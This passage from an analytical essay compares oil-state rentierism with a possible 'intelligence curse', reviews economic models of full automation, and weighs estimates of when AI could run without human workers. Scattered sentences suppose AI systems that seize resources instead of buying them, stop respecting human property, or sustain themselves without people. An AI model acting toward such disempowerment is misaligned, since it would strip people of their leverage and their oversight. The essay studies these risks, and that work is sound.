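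Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change*, using the same data. They argued that most of those two centuries reveal little about oil, because as late as 1949 only four countries produced even $100 worth per person (in 2007 dollars) and foreign companies kept most of the profits. Governments then nationalized the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic more than twice as often as countries with it. The difference was fivefold when Andersen and Ross counted only producers of at least $500 per person as oil countries.

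They also objected that Haber and Menaldo had no control group. Oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries moved much further toward democracy, so the change in oil states isn't evidence against a curse.

Andersen and Ross have the stronger argument, but the effect they found is modest and its size depends on the dates used. In one model, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 within five years if the change began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. They think this understates the harm because it averages autocracies with democracies that oil does not affect. Later reanalyses differ on whether the effect after 1980 is robust. Lall, who corrected for missing data, agrees with Andersen and Ross.

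Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using geology, since a country's politics cannot influence where oil formed. Cassidy (2019), in *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, used the location of sedimentary basins, where oil can form, to estimate how oil affects countries. Oil held back democracy and the state's ability to tax, and increased corruption. It also raised income per person without significantly harming the rest of the economy.

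If oil props up autocrats, they should weaken when production falls. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries whose production peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers, and by about 13 points if the peak came after 1980. Government revenue fell, and protests for democracy became more common. The improvement was smaller when Andersen and colleagues compared the countries that peaked after 1980 with countries that had no oil. The oil countries had been falling further behind before the peak. Afterwards, the gap stopped growing but did not close.

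Smith and Waldner remain skeptical of a general curse. They think it is largely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that the small ones distort the statistics because data sets include the sheikhdoms that lasted as separate states but not those that larger neighbors absorbed. When Smith and Waldner correct for this, the effect disappears. Latin American oil producers mostly became democratic, and oil may even have helped some new democracies last.

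The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that oil helps existing autocrats stay in power. *Resource Discoveries and the Political Survival of Dictators* (2024) finds that a large discovery lowers an autocrat's risk of losing power by 30% to 50%. *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2011) finds that sudden resource income has no effect on the political system of a democracy.

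### Citizens and migrants in Kuwait

Before Kuwait had oil, its economy depended on pearls and trade, and its rulers needed the merchants who controlled both. Around 1910 the ruler, Mubarak, raised taxes, and several of the richest pearl merchants left for Bahrain with their boats and crews. He canceled the taxes and asked them to return. By 1938 an oil company was paying a later ruler for drilling rights. The merchants set up an elected council that year, but the ruler dissolved it within months, after it demanded control of the company's payments. Jill Crystal, whose research Ross cites, found that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their merchants.

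About 5.1 million people lived in Kuwait in mid-2025, and roughly 30% were citizens. Citizens made up less than a fifth of the workforce, counting domestic workers, and most employed citizens worked for the government. Citizens pay no income tax. In its 2025–26 budget, the government expected more than four fifths of its revenue to come from oil and planned to spend about four fifths of the budget on wages and subsidies. That spending equals around $40,000 per citizen, although some of it goes to foreigners through government wages and subsidized electricity.

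Kuwaiti citizens' political rights have been less secure than their incomes. In October 1990, the ruling family was in exile from the Iraqi occupation and needed its citizens' loyalty, so it promised to restore the elected parliament it had suspended four years earlier. It kept the promise in 1992. In May 2024, with no such emergency, the emir suspended parliament for up to four years and met little open resistance. The government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, and so of their claim to a share of the oil money.

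Migrants do most of the work in Kuwait but have far less power than citizens. A migrant's right to stay depends on an employer, much as a Black South African's right to live in a city did under the pass laws. Since July 2025, foreigners who work for private companies have also needed their employer's approval to leave the country. Black South Africans could eventually organize because the mines and factories had no other workforce, whereas Kuwaiti employers can recruit from India, Egypt, Bangladesh and many other countries.

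Even skilled migrants proved replaceable. About 400,000 Palestinians lived in Kuwait in 1990, many of them teachers, engineers and officials. Palestinian leaders sided with Iraq when it invaded. Many Palestinians fled during the occupation, and afterward the Kuwaiti government forced out most of those who had stayed and refused to let others return. Egyptians and South Asians took over much of their work.

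Migrants have occasionally won concessions by acting together. When thousands of Bangladeshi cleaners in Kuwait went on strike in 2008, the government deported hundreds of them but also set a minimum wage of 40 dinars a month, then about $150, for cleaners on its contracts. A migrant's home government can bargain too. In 2018 the Philippines stopped sending workers after an employer murdered a Filipina maid, and Kuwait agreed that domestic workers could keep their passports and phones. In a 2023 dispute, Kuwait stopped issuing new work visas to Filipinos and recruited elsewhere.

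Kuwait's economy therefore depends more on migrants' work than on citizens' work, yet citizens live much better. Many receive support because they are citizens, for work that the country could easily do without. Being hard to replace might explain why one worker earns more than another, but it doesn't explain this support. These citizens' position depends on why the rulers keep paying.

### Why some oil rulers share the money

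Fear of revolt is one reason rulers share oil wealth. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that rulers do so when the threat is credible. Drago and Laine, whose argument about AI appears below, quote their comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, where Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970 during a leftist rebellion, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the money, they fell only from 263 to 109. Kuwait's emir announced a gift of 1,000 dinars, about $3,500, to every citizen in January 2011, as protests were spreading through the Arab world. The gift also marked two national anniversaries, so fear may not have been the only motive.

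This history contradicts a claim in a recent proposal to tax AI. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and write that "most of their citizens live in abject poverty." Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries where most citizens have free schooling and health care, and child mortality in Oman fell at one of the fastest rates in the world. The claim is closer to the truth for Venezuela, but poverty there became much worse as oil income collapsed after 2014. Equatorial Guinea would be a better example. A ruler with oil income doesn't need taxes, and may spend that income on the population or keep it.

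### Norway had a democracy first

When Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969, it had been independent since 1905 and all adults had been able to vote since 1913. It also had honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Voters could therefore decide what to do with the money, and their governments saved much of it. The national oil fund is now worth around $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per Norwegian, and governments aim to spend only its expected return. Drago and Laine quote Steinar Holden, a Norwegian economist who advised the finance ministry and doubts that countries without such institutions can easily copy this.

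Norway's government also still needed its people, since oil provides about 30% of its revenue and Norwegians work and pay taxes much as other Europeans do. Norway had both a strong democracy and a practical reason to keep its people educated and employed, so we cannot tell from its case whether the democracy alone would have been enough.

Guyana, where ExxonMobil discovered oil in 2015, has a weaker democracy and a larger windfall for its size. Oil already supplies more than 37% of government revenue. In 2020 the ruling party refused to leave office for five months after losing an election. Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, attribute this to problems older than the oil, mainly an electoral system that gives the winner nearly everything in a country with deep ethnic divisions. The crisis began in 2018, before the oil was flowing, so oil did not cause it. But Guyana has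 not had the income long enough to show whether the resource curse will set in later.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI could do to people in most countries what oil does in the worst rentier states, an effect they call the intelligence curse. In their account, governments and companies look after people because people earn them money or can threaten their power. A state builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax, and a company pays well because its rivals might hire its staff. If AI did the work, investing in people would earn governments and companies nothing. Parents might still want human teachers, but without wages they could not pay for them, and the state would have no financial reason to.

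They expect AI to be worse than oil. Rulers have a reason to develop other industries because oil runs out, but AI would keep improving. Oil states also need soldiers, officials and workers, all of whom AI with robots could replace. The bargaining example supports this point. The oil well left B's contribution intact, but AI that could do all of B's work would reduce B's share to nothing.

The oil states support the political half of the argument better than the economic half. Since the 1970s, oil income has probably made autocrats harder to remove, but it has not made most Kuwaitis or Omanis poor. Drago and Laine acknowledge Oman's case but argue that a ruler who shares wealth out of fear can stop once he is no longer afraid. Better surveillance and armed drones might remove that fear. If they are right, the greatest danger comes from AI that replaces soldiers and police as well as taxpayers,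 because rulers would then have no need for people's taxes and no reason to fear them.

The 36 countries whose oil production peaked generally became more democratic as their oil income fell. Income from AI may never fall, so states that depend on it might also not democratize this way.

In an optimistic version of Kuwait's model, machines would do the migrants' work and everyone else would live like Kuwaiti citizens. A government would still have to decide who counts as a citizen, and most of Kuwait's residents are not citizens. People in countries with no large AI companies could have no claim on the income from AI, just as people in Kuwait's poorer neighbors have no claim on its oil income.

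Who collects the money also matters. Oil had no clear effect on democracy when foreign companies kept most of the profits, perhaps because governments still needed other revenue. AI income also goes to companies first. In 2022, taxes on companies made up only 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A government that lost its revenue from taxes on wages would therefore need far more from business. By Bates and Lien's reasoning, AI companies would then get the best terms from governments, because they could threaten to move.

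### A tax on AI use

Irwin and colleagues share Drago and Laine's worry, which they connect to "gradual disempowerment," and propose a token tax. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. The company would pay a percentage of each customer's bill, such as 10%, to the country where the customer lives, so Greece or Argentina could collect the tax even if the model ran in an American data center. The tax is meant for a period when labor's share of income has fallen but people are still the main consumers.

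The cloud companies that run the models would check how many tokens each AI company sold. If that failed, the tax office would charge a standard rate for that type of model. Norway similarly taxes oil at an official price, so that companies cannot lower their tax by reporting a low one. As a last resort, auditors would look inside the model. Irwin and colleagues admit that only this last method would work at present. An AI company could count the same text as fewer tokens, or hide the tokens its model uses while reasoning. A business could also run a freely available model on its own machines, where no cloud company would see it.

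The token tax would miss much of the automation that prompted it. It would apply only to final customers, to avoid discouraging investment, so a bank that replaced its clerks with AI would apparently owe nothing for the tokens it bought. Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computation because a task needs the same number of tokens even when models become more efficient. But their tax is a percentage of the bill, so it would raise less if competition forced companies to lower prices as models became more efficient.

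The tax would also have powerful opponents. AI companies might move to countries with lower taxes, and high rates could slow innovation. Irwin and colleagues suggest exempting small companies and phasing the tax in only once AI profits become very large. When European countries began taxing digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs. A group of countries acting together, such as the European Union, would be harder to intimidate.

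A successful token tax could pay for pensions and schools, but it would not restore people's bargaining power as taxpayers. Suppose someone with no wages receives $100 from the state and spends $20 of it on AI services. A 10% tax would return $2 to the state, so the state would save money by paying that person nothing. If the tax fell mainly on foreigners or the owners of AI companies, the government would have an income that did not depend on most of its people, as an oil state does. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax while they still have reasons to. Norway's experience supports acting early, since its voters settled how to use the oil money while the state still relied on their work and taxes.

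## Whether an economy run by AI would still need human work

Someone who lives on money from the state has little bargaining power as a taxpayer, but might still have some as a worker. Several economists expect people to keep earning wages even after AI can do every job better than they can. If so, the owners of AI, or AI systems themselves, might have a reason to treat people well. We can test that idea by first assuming that everyone respects property, so anyone who wants land, energy or labor has to buy it. Whether a powerful AI would rather take these things than buy them is a separate question.

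### A model of full automation

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) presents an unusually general model of such an economy. Each kind of work, such as accounting or nursing, can be done by people or by computers with enough compute. An hour of accounting might take 1 unit of compute and an hour of nursing 50. Full automation, which Restrepo calls artificial general intelligence, means that the compute required is finite for every kind of work, though it may be very large. This includes physical jobs, because computers can control machines, and "compute" then includes the energy those machines use.

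The amount of compute grows without limit, while the number of people stays the same. Markets are competitive, so workers earn what their work adds to output, and compute goes wherever it produces the most.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if keeping the amount of it fixed would either stop the economy from growing or make the work's value rise without limit. Likely examples are producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, science and keeping order. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while the rest of the economy grows, without becoming enormously valuable. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of academic economists as examples.

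AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work. Suppose people do all the maintenance on the power grid. The number of people is limited, while compute lets the rest of the economy expand, so an extra hour of maintenance becomes more and more valuable. The amount of compute needed to replace that hour stays the same, and its value stays roughly the same too. Eventually it becomes worthwhile to move some compute to the grid. People may keep working there alongside the machines, but the grid no longer depends on them. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human, because it never becomes valuable enough to justify the compute.

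From then on, an hour of human work in a job that AI also does is worth exactly the compute it saves. A nurse whose hour would take 50 units of compute frees those 50 units for something else. We can therefore add human work to the stock of compute:

Output = A(Q + H) + N

Q is the amount of compute, and H is the work of people whose skills compete with AI, measured in the compute needed to replace it. A (here a number, not a group) is the output per unit of compute. N is the output of everyone else, mainly from work that AI doesn't do. N has an upper limit because employers would switch to AI if these people cost more than the compute that could replace them.

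By the formula, the nurse earns 50 an hour if A is 1. Someone who could work as either a nurse or an accountant should choose nursing, because it saves more compute. Workers who produce N earn less than it would cost to replace them. Additional compute does not raise anyone's wage, so the owners of compute receive all the growth and labor's share of income falls towards zero.

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy without any AI. A few workers could always set up a zone where they produced things the old way, and they would do so if they could make more there than they earned outside. But the proof covers only total wages, so workers in some occupations could still lose. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out another limit in *Discussion*, a published comment on the model. The proof compares full automation with no automation at all, and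 today's economy is already partly automated. Today's workers could therefore lose from further automation even if full automation would leave workers better off than no automation.

### Good pay without leverage

Suppose A is 1, N is 0 and H is 100, and then all humans stop working.

| Compute (Q) | Output before the strike | Total wages | Labor share | Fall in output during the strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
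| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 99,900 | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Workers earn the same in every row, but their strike matters less and less.

Economists often describe existing economies with a Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies the contributions of workers and machines. In a simple version, output is the square root of the product of compute and labor, and workers receive half of it. With 900 units of compute and 100 of labor, output is 300 and total wages are 150. If compute grows to 9,900, total wages rise to about 497, because more machines make each worker more valuable. If all workers strike, output falls to zero, however much compute there is. In this economy, workers' pay and their power to disrupt rise together, which may be why people tend to assume that one implies the other.

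Under full automation, the strikers would lose their wages, but the strike would not reduce the owners' income. With 900 units of compute, the owners lose 100 in output but save 100 in wages, so they have 900 either way. Adding some N would not change this, because the people who produce N receive all of it as wages. South African mining companies, by contrast, came to want a settlement because strikes cost them a great deal of money.

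In the earlier bargaining example, group B got nothing once A could produce everything alone, but these workers still earn 100 because the owners compete to hire them. If the owners stopped competing, as South Africa's gold mines did when they recruited together, the workers would get only what they could make by themselves. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that "we would not be missed" in a fully automated one.

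An economy run by AI could still need human work for a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ in 2023. If replacing a person took as much computing as a brain does, replacing eight billion people would have taken at least 80,000 times the computing power the world had. But the brain may be a poor guide to how much computing a job needs, since a cheap computer already does arithmetic that once took rooms full of clerks. Restrepo also cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would make the human contribution negligible.

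Thompson and colleagues question whether compute will keep growing so fast. The performance of ordinary processors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018, although the chips used for AI have kept improving for longer. If compute in the example stopped at 900, human work would always make up a tenth of output, but the owners would still lose nothing from a strike.

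### The last essential jobs

Before full automation, AI could make workers more powerful. When machines do something very cheaply, people spend less on it and more on whatever machines cannot do. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) gives the example of corn, which costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm because of machinery, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs around $4 because people still do much of the transport, processing and selling. Farming employed at least 80% of American workers in the eighteenth century and employs less than 2% now, yet real income per worker is about 25 times higher and workers still receive roughly two thirds of national income.

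If AI did most jobs almost for free, the people doing the remaining essential ones could earn a great deal, and could halt the economy by stopping work. How they lost this power would depend on what had limited AI. If compute was scarce, AI would take over each task gradually, once it became worth the compute, and in Restrepo's model total wages would rise throughout. If compute was plentiful and only the know-how was missing, wages in an occupation would drop as soon as someone worked out how to automate its last task, because workers would lose the extra pay they had earned while nobody else could do the job.

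People could therefore have more leverage than ever shortly before losing most of it. High wages in that period would be weak evidence that their position was secure.

### Comparative advantage

The economist Noah Smith makes the best-known argument that people would keep good jobs. His *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) describes a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but still hires one, because typing would take time away from deals. The secretary gives up much less by typing and so has the comparative advantage in it. Smith applies the same reasoning to a doctor and an AI. The first three figures below are his, and the $50 is invented.

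| | Medical appointment | Electrical engineering |
|---|---|---|
| AI, using one gigaflop of compute | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Human doctor, in one hour | $200 | $50 |

The AI is five times better than the doctor at medicine, but together they produce more if the doctor sees the patient and the AI does the engineering. They produce $2,200 that way and $1,050 if they swap. The doctor keeps the job because the AI's compute is more valuable in engineering.

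This works only while compute is scarce. Suppose compute becomes so plentiful that another gigaflop earns only $500 in either job. AI then sees patients too, and a doctor who provides a fifth as much care as a gigaflop does earns $100. Restrepo illustrates this with two trading countries of very different sizes. The small country can specialize in one good but cannot make enough of it for the large one, so the large country makes both, and its costs set the price. In the same way, the cost of an AI doctor would set the pay of human doctors.

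Smith replies that no amount of compute would be enough, because a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for it and its price would keep rising. Restrepo's basic model has a fixed list of jobs and a fixed technology, so the value of compute levels off. When Restrepo lets AI do scientific research as well, each unit of compute produces more over time. The formula then implies that human wages also rise, as Smith expects. Workers would gain no leverage from this, however. If A in the earlier example doubled to 2, wages would double to 200, but output would also double, and a general strike would still cut it by 10%, 1% or 0.1%.

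Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, built an online tool to illustrate comparative advantage. It shows that even if AI were much better than people at everything, total output would be highest if people kept doing some of the work. Krier acknowledged that this is not enough to ensure that people flourish. As Charles Dillon explains in *On comparative advantage and AGI*, comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but not what anyone earns for it. About a billion people in Africa each have a comparative advantage in something, yet cannot afford a healthy diet.

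Horses also had a comparative advantage, in pulling things, but cars and tractors still largely replaced them. Dillon cites figures showing that their numbers have fallen by about 40% worldwide since 1890 and by 90% in Europe. In Smith's account, the main problem was that horses needed city land for stables and people to look after them, and both the land and the people could earn more in other uses. Feed mattered less because it was getting cheaper. Horses may still have been able to do useful work, but not enough to cover the cost of keeping them.

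Unlike horses, people can learn new jobs, own land and shares, and vote for governments that support them. But someone who lives only on wages, with no property and no vote, would be in a position similar to a horse's.

### When people and AI need the same things

Matthew Barnett, a researcher on the economics of AI, argued in 2025 that full automation could push wages below what a person needs to stay alive. This could happen if AI workers were close substitutes for people and something both needed, such as land, remained scarce.

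Suppose output is the square root of workers times land, with half going to workers and half to landowners. With 100 people and 100 units of land, output is 100 and each person earns 0.5. Now add 9,900 AI workers, each as productive as a person. Output rises to 1,000, but 10,000 workers share half of it, so each earns 0.05. If survival costs 0.1, nobody can live on a wage. Rent per unit of land also rises tenfold, which would probably make food more expensive.

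Restrepo accepts that wages can fall if other resources are scarce, but expects the damage to be limited because AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. A tenfold improvement in technology would bring the wage in this example back to 0.5. Restrepo also notes that the combined income from labor and land cannot fall. In the example, total human wages drop from 50 to 5 while rents rise from 50 to 500. The 100 people would all be much richer if they owned the land in equal shares, but if only five of them owned it, the other 95 would starve unless someone supported them.

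Energy could cause the same problem, because AI's owners might bid up its price until many people could not afford electricity or even food. Smith gives two precedents for rich buyers draining a local resource. Agribusiness uses most of the water in the Colorado River, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and many historians think that growing crops for sale worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. When he reposted the essay on his newsletter, Noahpinion, two years later, Smith stressed that his optimism depends on some limit that affects AI but not people. He suggested laws to keep data centers from using too much land and energy.

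Such a limit may already exist, because chips are very hard to make. Smith cites a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, while energy prices have changed little. If chip factories remain the main constraint, AI would leave plenty of energy for people. If chips become easy to make, people and AI would compete directly for energy. Smith expects governments to step in before many people starve, but that protection would come from people's political power, not the value of their work.

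People might also lose access to tools. Suppose a tailor can sew 10 shirts a day with a machine and 1 by hand, while a robot can sew 100 with the same machine. Renting the machine is worth at most 9 shirts a day to the tailor, but up to 100, less running costs, to the robot's owner. The owner outbids the tailor, who goes back to sewing by hand. Building more machines may not help, because investors will supply tailors only if doing so pays as well as supplying robots. Wages could then fall even while the economy boomed, unless tools for human workers improved about as quickly as AI did.

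Restrepo's proof about total wages does not cover this case, because workers in the old-fashioned zone need only their skills. Ownership again makes a large difference, because a tailor who owned the machine could rent it out and live far better than by sewing.

### Paying for the human touch

Restrepo expects that AI with enough compute will make up for any lack of human warmth. An AI therapist could be available at any hour and never tire, and few parents would refuse their child a better diagnosis because it came from a machine. Thompson and colleagues are less sure, because fans watch athletes partly to see other people struggle and win, and a machine could not replace an athlete in that role however well it played.

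The economist Philip Trammell asks how much this could matter in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). In one example, a person's satisfaction depends on machine-made goods, K, and human services, L:

Satisfaction = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

Machine-made goods can add up to 10 and human services only up to 1, so people could live well with no human services at all. Yet as goods become more plentiful, people spend nearly all their money on each other's work. If everyone has one unit of human services, the formula gives these results:

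| Machine-made goods per person | Value of one more unit of goods | Value of one more unit of human services | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.37 | 99% |

People who already have more cars, clothes and excellent food than they can use would rather have a concert ticket than twice as much of everything else. Machine-made goods are abundant and almost free, so they account for very little spending.

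Trammell nevertheless thinks that human services will probably slow the fall in the labor share without stopping it. The formula treats machine-made goods as one product that people tire of, but inventors keep adding new ones. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their money on songs, but they bought cars and phones instead. The original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales has fallen from over half in 1940 to under a fifth, largely because other companies kept inventing new drinks.

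Human services also take up customers' time. If machines offered far better ways to spend an evening, people might skip a human performance even if it were free. Other spending could also grow without limit. Two countries in an arms race may never feel they have enough weapons, and some people would pay almost anything for extra years of life. The very rich might compete to own the most capital instead of to hire the most musicians.

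Some of these comparisons are weaker than others, because people who don't care which company made their drink may care a great deal whether a person is playing the piano. Trammell accepts that even a vast effort might never produce entertainment that people prefer to watching Lionel Messi or the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But a few stars could collect most of the money spent on human performers. In the United States, the arts, entertainment and recreation sector makes up 1.1% of the economy, and its wages make up less than 0.6%. Even if that share grew many times over, it would not replace the wages people earn now.

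### Who would miss the work

Whether people keep good wages and whether anyone depends on them have different answers in several of these cases.

| Main assumption | Wages | Labor share | What a general strike would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some essential work still needs people | Can rise with output | Can stay high | Stop much of the economy |
| AI can do everything, and only compute and human skill are scarce | Stay level, or rise with technology | Falls towards zero | Do less and less damage |
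| AI and people also compete for scarce land, energy or machines | Can fall below subsistence | Falls towards zero | Do less and less damage |
| Customers insist on human-made services, and never tire of them | Can be high | Can stay high | Deprive customers, but leave power plants and factories running |

The bargaining power in the last row is narrow, even though that row looks the most hopeful. Chefs and musicians might win better pay by withholding their services from rich owners who wanted them, but an owner depends much less on a concert than on a working mine. With billions of people looking for work, owners could also replace these workers easily unless the workers organized.

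Human services would give people even less leverage over AI systems that acted for themselves. Imagine an island whose inhabitants earn good wages by singing to each other and cutting each other's hair, but import all their food and electricity. Their wages can make up much of the island's income, but they can pay for imports only by selling something outsiders want or by owning property abroad. If AI systems ran the farms and power plants, everyone else would be in the islanders' position. People who owned land or compute could live on the rent and pay others for services. Without such property, people could still pay each other for services, but they would have nothing to trade for food unless the AI systems also wanted those services.

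Smith assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, but worries that this might one day stop being true. High wages would then depend on whether AI systems continued to respect human property. People could not enforce that by refusing to work unless the AI's power lines and chip factories would fail without their labor.

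## How many people AI systems need now, and when they might need none

AI systems would fail today without people. They run on chips in data centers, which need electricity, cooling and constant repair, and people still do much of that work. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests AI systems, has proposed a milestone for the end of this dependence. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she defined self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems, with the machines and industry behind them, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

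The definition depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. An AI might be intelligent enough to operate the power grid through robots, but if few robots existed and humans still operated the grid, the AI might not keep running for long without people.

### Who keeps a data center running

Few people work inside a data center. Fortune (2026) cites a US Chamber of Commerce estimate of under 200 local jobs at a typical one. The big new AI sites employ more. According to Quartz (2026), Meta expects to keep about 500 permanent workers in Louisiana, where roughly 5,000 are building its data center, and Microsoft plans up to 600 permanent jobs in La Porte, Indiana. *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* (Pitcock, 2026) gives a higher figure, typically more than a thousand people per site as operations grow, but Pitcock is an Oracle executive making the case for data centers to the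 towns that host them. Quartz puts the expected permanent staff at one of his sites, in Abilene, Texas, in the low hundreds, so the lower figures are probably more accurate.

These workers keep the generators, cooling and wiring running around the clock and replace parts that fail. Supplying the electricity takes many more people elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research organization, reports that the Abilene data center burns natural gas on site and also draws on the grid, while a two-gigawatt campus under construction in the next county will have its own gas-fired supply. Having its own supply makes a data center less dependent on the people who run the grid, but people still have to operate the turbines, gas wells and pipelines.

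Robots are starting to do some of the repairs. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), based on WIRED's reporting, describes two-armed robots that Meta has been testing on cabling work in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. They are slower than technicians and work under supervision. The technology site tbreak adds that the robots have trouble with cables on the floor and need people to open doors for them, and that an inspection robot's camera cannot tell a red light from a green one. Other robots already move heavy racks at Meta sites in Iowa and Virginia, according to Novara Media's *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres*. One worker estimated that a good cable-swapping robot could do up to 80% of the work in some jobs.

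### Chips, mines and cables

AI Impacts, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates that an AI chip lasts about five to seven years. Replacing one requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with only a few important companies at each step. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. Much of what their engineers know is unwritten and learned on the job, and other companies have found it hard to copy.

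Further back in the supply chain, miners dig very pure quartz, and factories turn it into the silicon wafers that chips are made from. All of these businesses need products that other people make. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robots and self-driving cars, discussed the problem with Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026). His examples include loggers, and the technicians who climb telephone poles or squeeze through crawl spaces to connect fiber optic cables. People also have to unload self-driving trucks.

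If all these people stopped work, some of the effects on AI systems would come much sooner than others. A gas plant without fuel or operators would shut down almost at once. A data center that could get no new chips would lose perhaps a sixth of its existing ones a year, assuming that chips last six years and are of mixed ages, and fewer at first if most were new. Power workers could therefore threaten a strike with much more urgent effects than miners or chipmakers could. An AI cut off from new chips might have several years to find another source.

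Nobody has counted the people in this chain. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of humans, and Lee agrees, but neither gives a calculation. Data center staff can account for only a small part of that number. Quartz reports roughly 3,000 more data center projects at various stages in the United States, and at 200 people each they would employ 600,000. If Cotra's guess is about right, nearly all the people AI depends on work outside data centers, and most of them probably don't think of themselves as working for AI.

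### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee and Cotra disagree first about robot bodies. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, which a human hand's many touch sensors help it apply. Lee doubts that any humanoid robot (one with human-like arms and legs) comes close to matching the hand. Cotra suspects that software limits robots more than their bodies do, as she thinks it did with self-driving cars. If so, better software could make existing robots useful very quickly.

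Lee also worries about upkeep. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor is not worth having, while a human body can work for decades and heals when it gets cut. Six years before the exchange, he wrote that delivery robots from the company Starship seemed about to appear everywhere. They worked well but are still not everywhere, and he suspects that repairs and thin profits are part of the reason. Once someone builds a humanoid that can do what people do, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to put 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones to work.

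Chipmaking also depends on knowledge that engineers have never written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these skills because automating them is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out what it had missed by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first.

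Lee's best argument may be that the last 1% of each job will still need a person. It is usually cheaper for a factory to bolt a specialized machine to the floor and hire someone to carry parts to it than to buy a humanoid robot. So he expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job, keep a person for the rest and expand production. If a chip took 1% as much labor as before but the industry made a hundred times as many chips, it would employ just as many people. Workers would also have to be where the work is, such as at a mine in Chile. Cotra replies that general-purpose robots will eventually become able to do all these leftover tasks at around the same time, much as language models did with coding, essay writing and conversation.

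Cotra also thinks AI could skip most of this. Very intelligent systems might direct laboratory research, with people or robots doing the physical work, and develop microscopic, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee does not rule this out but thinks it could take decades. He points out that airplanes outperform birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that matches a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. Observers could not track progress on this route by watching production grow, so if Cotra is right about it, human leverage could disappear without much warning.

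A less exotic alternative is to build industry up from simple machines instead of copying all of today's economy. Clark, in *Import AI 480*, describes a 2016 NASA paper on doing this on the moon with a total of 12 to 41 tonnes of cargo from Earth, including robots, excavators and 3D printers. The robots would first build machines like those of the 1700s, then work up to modern technology, which would take a few decades by the paper's estimate. But Earth would keep sending cameras, computers and motors for the first few generations of machines, so even this plan would depend on human factories for a long time.

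### What robots could do by late 2026

Factories can now make humanoid robots in large numbers. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that companies built about 16,000 in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. For the first half of 2026, the research firm Counterpoint counted about 22,000, while the head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments at more than 40,000, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026). The counts may differ because companies don't all agree on whether a robot on wheels is a humanoid. In the fall, one maker of consumer robots went from its 5,000th unit to its 10,000th in 14 days, according to *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* (Zhang, 2026).

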